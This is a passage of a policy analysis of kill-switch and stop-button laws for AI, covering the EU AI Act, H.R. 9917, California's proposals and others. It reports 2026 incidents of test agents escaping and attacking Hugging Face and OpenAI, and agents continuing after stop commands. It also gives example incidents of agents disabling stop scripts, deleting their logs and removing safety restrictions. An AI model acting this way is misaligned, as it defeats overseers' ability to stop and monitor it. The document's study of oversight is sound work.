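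Recording only whether a stop occurred also doesn't show how well it worked. The July incident would probably count as stopped because Hugging Face removed the agents from its servers, even though they continued to attack OpenAI's network for six more days. A future study could record when the first warning came, when the harm ended and whether the system was still running elsewhere.

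## What the laws require: from the EU's stop button to the AI Kill Switch Act

None of the stops in the summer of 2026 was based on a law about stopping AI. The American government used export controls against Anthropic's models, and Hugging Face defended its own servers. Perez notes that Congress has enacted no rules for halting an AI system, and that state laws require reporting, assessment or disclosure but give nobody the power to interrupt a system. The European Union adopted a rule on stop buttons in 2024, but it does not apply yet.

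### The EU's stop button

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include AI that screens job applicants or assesses whether people can repay a loan, and AI safety components in products such as lifts. The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, must let people intervene in its operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The procedure must halt the system in a safe state. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, decides who may press the button and, under Article 26, must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

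According to Perez, the rule leaves the hardest questions open, including when someone may stop the system, what counts as a safe state, what to do about a system that evades the stop, and who is accountable if nobody acts in time. Suppose a hiring system ranks 400 applicants and queues rejection emails to 350 of them. An overseer notices that it has marked down everyone over fifty and presses the stop button. The ranking stops, but the emails may still go out, and Article 14 does not settle whether that is a safe state. It also sets no time limit and requires the provider to do only what is "appropriate and proportionate". ISO 13850 is much more specific about machines. The European oversight standard now in draft may supply some of the missing detail.

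The Act would not require a stop button for the file-clearing agent, because tidying a company's servers is not on its list of high-risk uses. Article 93 lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the general-purpose model behind such an agent, but this is a regulatory procedure for taking a product off the market and would be slow in an emergency.

The stop-button rule was due to take effect in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review gives both dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

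### Two precedents from 2024

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) would have applied much earlier, requiring developers to have the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training one of the largest models. The timing matters because a model can do harm before its release, as OpenAI's agents did during an internal test. The requirement would have covered both training and use, but only for copies the developer controlled.

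Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. R Street, a free-market think tank, recalls in *California's AI Contradiction* that he used his veto message to call for regulation grounded in "empirical evidence and science" and to object to strict standards for "even the most basic functions" of AI systems. He was objecting to the bill's breadth, not to developers being able to shut a model down.

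In May of the same year, sixteen companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to define intolerable levels of risk and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those levels. Press reports described this as agreement on a "kill switch", which the text does not promise. A company could honour the commitments without having any means of halting a model already in use.

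### Which companies the AI Kill Switch Act covers

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, have proposed a much more detailed law, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Congress lists it as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July 2026. The text on Lieu's website dates from ten days earlier, so details may have changed.

The bill tells the Secretary of Homeland Security to write rules through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The rules would apply to a company that meets three conditions:

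- It operates an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, or a product that incorporates one.
- It offers that technology to others, for example as an online service.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year.

The bill does not cover the company with the file-clearing agent, because the company does not offer the agent to anyone. It probably covers the developer of the underlying model, but it does not cover a start-up with an equally capable model and little revenue. The computing-power threshold would also miss a growing number of capable models each year, as training them takes less computing power, unless the secretary lowered it in the annual revision of definitions that the bill requires.

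Rep. Lieu said in an interview posted by his office that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, because a developer cannot fix a model that people have already downloaded. The bill does not explicitly exempt these models, so a large developer that also sells access to its open-weight model might still have to be able to stop its own service, but nobody would be required to be able to stop the downloaded copies.

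### What those companies would have to be able to do

A covered company would need the technical capability to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use, and shut the system down. Suspending one account is the least disruptive of these, but it would not have helped in June, when the government's order covered foreign nationals. The bill does not require companies to sort users by nationality, so Anthropic could have met every requirement in it and still have had to withdraw its models from everyone.

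Under the bill, the secretary only has to consider requiring a set of graduated measures, which include throttling a system, disabling one capability, and moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. The last of these would help a hospital whose appointment system relied on the model. If the secretary left the graduated measures out of the final rule, companies would have to maintain only the four basic stops. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lieu nevertheless lists the ability to throttle a system among the requirements.

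All four act on the model and its users' access. They would stop the file-clearing agent from issuing new requests, but a deletion job it had already scheduled for midnight would still run. The deployer would have to cancel that job, and the bill doesn't require the deployer to do so.

The bill also doesn't require anyone to test the switch. A company that corrects a "technical defect" within 30 days of discovering it has not violated the law. Read literally, this 30-day exemption covers a developer whose switch fails in an emergency because of a software fault. The exemption makes sense for a late form but much less for the switch itself, and it removes one of the main reasons to test.

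### What would trigger an order

The secretary could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds.

| Covered incident | Does the bill require damage? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down | No | An agent disables its stop script |
| Conduct that neither developer nor operator intended | Yes: at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage | An agent shuts off a city's water supply |
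| Concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | No | An agent deletes entries from its own log |
| Loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal nobody intended | No | An agent removes its safety restrictions without permission |

The three kinds of incident that require no damage could be very common. If carrying on after a stop command counts as interference, 100,000 stop commands would produce about 1,400 covered incidents at the failure rate *ShutdownMod* found in real developers' sessions. The developer would have 15 days to report each one it became aware of. An agency with that many reports could easily overlook the serious ones.

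The file-deleting agent, by contrast, might trigger nothing. It did not resist or hide anything, and the damage came to far less than $100 million. This result is sensible because the company can suspend its own harness without a cabinet secretary's involvement.

The secretary could use the emergency power only after an incident had happened. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* relays the sponsors' description of a power over systems that "can cause" catastrophic harm, which suggests earlier action. But the bill mentions a "credible risk" of an incident only as the starting point for the graduated measures, not for the emergency power. The difference may be small in practice, because a system on its way to causing ten deaths would often have evaded a monitor first, and that alone would count as an incident.

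More awkwardly, the bill excludes from covered incidents anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking part in a structured test when they broke into Hugging Face. The company could have argued that the exclusion applied, and the government could have argued that the test ended when the agents left their isolated environment. The government's reading is more natural, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and lawyers could spend days arguing over this while the agents kept working. The bill could settle the question by stating that the exclusion ends when a system leaves its test environment.

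### Who gives the order, and what review follows

The secretary would act through CISA's director after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom can veto the order. The order must be proportionate to the incident. As soon as practicable, the company must preserve the model's weights and records of its operation, notify users as far as it can, and confirm that it has carried out the order. CISA then checks that the company has complied through an audit, the system's data, an inspection or other forensic work. The secretary also reports to Congress.

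The independent check is one of the bill's best features, because a company's own confirmation is not enough. In July, for example, OpenAI overlooked a model version. Preserving the weights instead of deleting them may also give an agent less reason to resist shutdown.

A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but it has to obey in the meantime. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company also has 60 days from the order's issue to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review it. This sequence suits an emergency, because waiting for a judge would delay the stop too long. A mistaken order would hurt the company and its customers, who might lose the service for a week or more before anyone outside the department looked at the evidence.

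Unlike ISO 13850, which has rules for reset and restart, the bill does not say how a stop ends. A company that had fixed the fault would have no defined test to pass, and no official would be required to let it resume.

Disobeying an order would cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. The larger penalty would be ruinous for a company that earns $500 million a year from its models, or about $1.4 million a day. A company that earns $40 billion a year could pay each day's penalty with less than five hours' revenue. For the largest developers, the stronger threat is that the secretary can refer the case to the Attorney General, who can go to court.

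### Other bills in Congress

Feldgoise and colleagues include Senate bill S. 5417 and a bill by Representative Tom Kean, a New Jersey Republican, among recent proposals to require kill switches. Kean introduced his bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, on 24 September. According to his press release, carried by Targeted News Service, it would require AI developers to install an emergency kill switch. Like H.R. 9917, it therefore places the duty on developers, but Congress would still have to decide whether an official could order them to use the switch.

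The SAFE AI Act, which three representatives outlined on 19 November, includes a targeted emergency power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. An official could use this power before any harm occurred, but would have to judge how serious and immediate the danger was. H.R. 9917 has firmer criteria, but its power would become available later. A law could combine early action with firm criteria by listing events that count as immediate danger, such as an agent leaving its test environment.

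This Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any of these bills that has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### California's second attempt

Newsom signed executive order N-9-26 on 18 September 2026, after the summer's incidents. The order asked experts to consider a shutoff and independent audits but did not itself require a shutoff, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). The experts' recommendations were due on 16 November, and the state published them two days later.

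*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out the main proposals. Companies would have to develop containment protocols for shutting down their models, and an independent party would verify them. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It would also set baseline safety standards and could limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI without human input.

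Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters report, adds that developers of large systems would have to show they can shut them down. H.R. 9917 does not require this. The state's power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, so the company gets the first chance to act.

That condition would not have helped on 27 June, because OpenAI's staff saw no need to stop the test, rather than refusing to. The proposal to shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours is more relevant. A report on the June warning would have been due by 29 June under the shorter deadline and by 12 July under the longer one, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems. H.R. 9917 also allows 15 days. Even the shorter deadline works only if staff recognise a warning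 as an incident.

AI companies now choose and pay their own auditors, which weakens verification. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. The panel suggests that officials themselves consider assigning the evaluations. An auditor who did not depend on the company for the next contract could more easily report a failed shutdown.

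The recommendations are not law, but legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with them to enact "real shutdown authority". In the week of the recommendations, California's attorney general also sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by the company's agents. If the suit succeeds, developers will have a financial reason to stop a doubtful test early, even without new legislation.

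### Forty instruments, seven binding duties

Binding duties to stop a system are rare; Perez found seven in a survey of forty instruments. Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, which Perez discusses, provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services. The phrase suggests stopping a whole service, whereas the EU's button stops an individual system. In the United States, the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also covers deactivating AI systems, but it is voluntary.

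None of the forty fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. Legislators have usually done better with older technology. In 1893 Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes so that the engineer of a train "can control its speed". That law could be short because it was obvious who would use the brakes and what they would stop. An AI agent may depend on a developer, a deployer and a cloud provider at once, and a law that requires only "a kill switch" leaves them to work out who should act.

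### Who should hold the power

Frazier and Klaassen (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The proposals differ on who would use the switch and when its use would be justified.

| Law or proposal | Who decides to stop the system | When |
|---|---|---|
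| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A person the deployer has assigned | Left to the deployer and its overseers |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | After a covered incident |
| SAFE AI Act outline | An authority with targeted emergency powers | When a model poses a serious and immediate danger |
| California's recommendations | The company first, then the state | In an emergency, if the company refuses to act |

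In Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026), Lieu argues for a federal power because AI systems now carry out financial transactions and control transport, and the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down those that go rogue. The June withdrawal, which relied on export law, supports his point about process. H.R. 9917 would at least have required a defined incident, a proportionate response and a route to court.

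DW objects that the Act would still rely on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. So would every proposal in the table that involves an official, because the official gives the order and the company carries it out. Penalties and inspections can make a company more willing to comply, but they can't give it a working switch during an emergency. A demonstration beforehand, as California proposes, therefore matters more than the size of the fine.

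An official also has to know who should receive the order. Feldgoise and colleagues advise matching the stop to the incident, which requires finding whoever controls the right measure. H.R. 9917 is written on the assumption that this is the developer. If the bill had been in force when Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion, the secretary would have had a covered incident but no one to send the order to.

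Perez proposes that everyone who can halt part of an agentic system be required to maintain the capacity to do so. Supervisors and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to the evidence, and officials could order a stop at the infrastructure level. In July, such an order might have gone to a cloud provider that carried the agents' traffic, before anyone had identified the developer. It would probably have interrupted service for other customers too, which is a reason to reserve this power for cases where no narrower stop is available. Perez also wants safeguards for when the stop fails, including fallbacks that don't depend on AI.

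For most incidents, the people closest to the harness should decide whether to stop the system, because they can act fastest and with the least collateral damage. The case for government power is strongest when a company refuses to act or when a system has spread beyond any one company's control. The proposals deal with the first situation much better than the second.

### Whether the laws use the IEEE and ISO standards

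H.R. 9917 does not mention IEEE, ISO or any of their standards. It gives CISA 180 days after enactment to publish voluntary standards for shutting down AI systems, but the binding rule is due 90 days earlier. Companies could therefore learn what the rule requires three months before they receive official guidance on how to comply.

Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't refer to any standard either. The EU relies on European standards written to support the Act, some of which draw on ISO/IEC work. The closest thing to a direct link is the California panel's recommendation that the state refer to national and international standards when it sets its own.

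Legislators would have to write the emergency trigger themselves, rather than just refer to the existing AI standards. Bureau of AI points out that ISO/IEC 23894, ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework can all help an organisation to set a trigger, but none of them defines one. For the stop itself, CISA could borrow the rules on priority and reset from ISO 13850 and the testing framework from TS 8200, and add a time limit and a check for scheduled tasks and helper agents.
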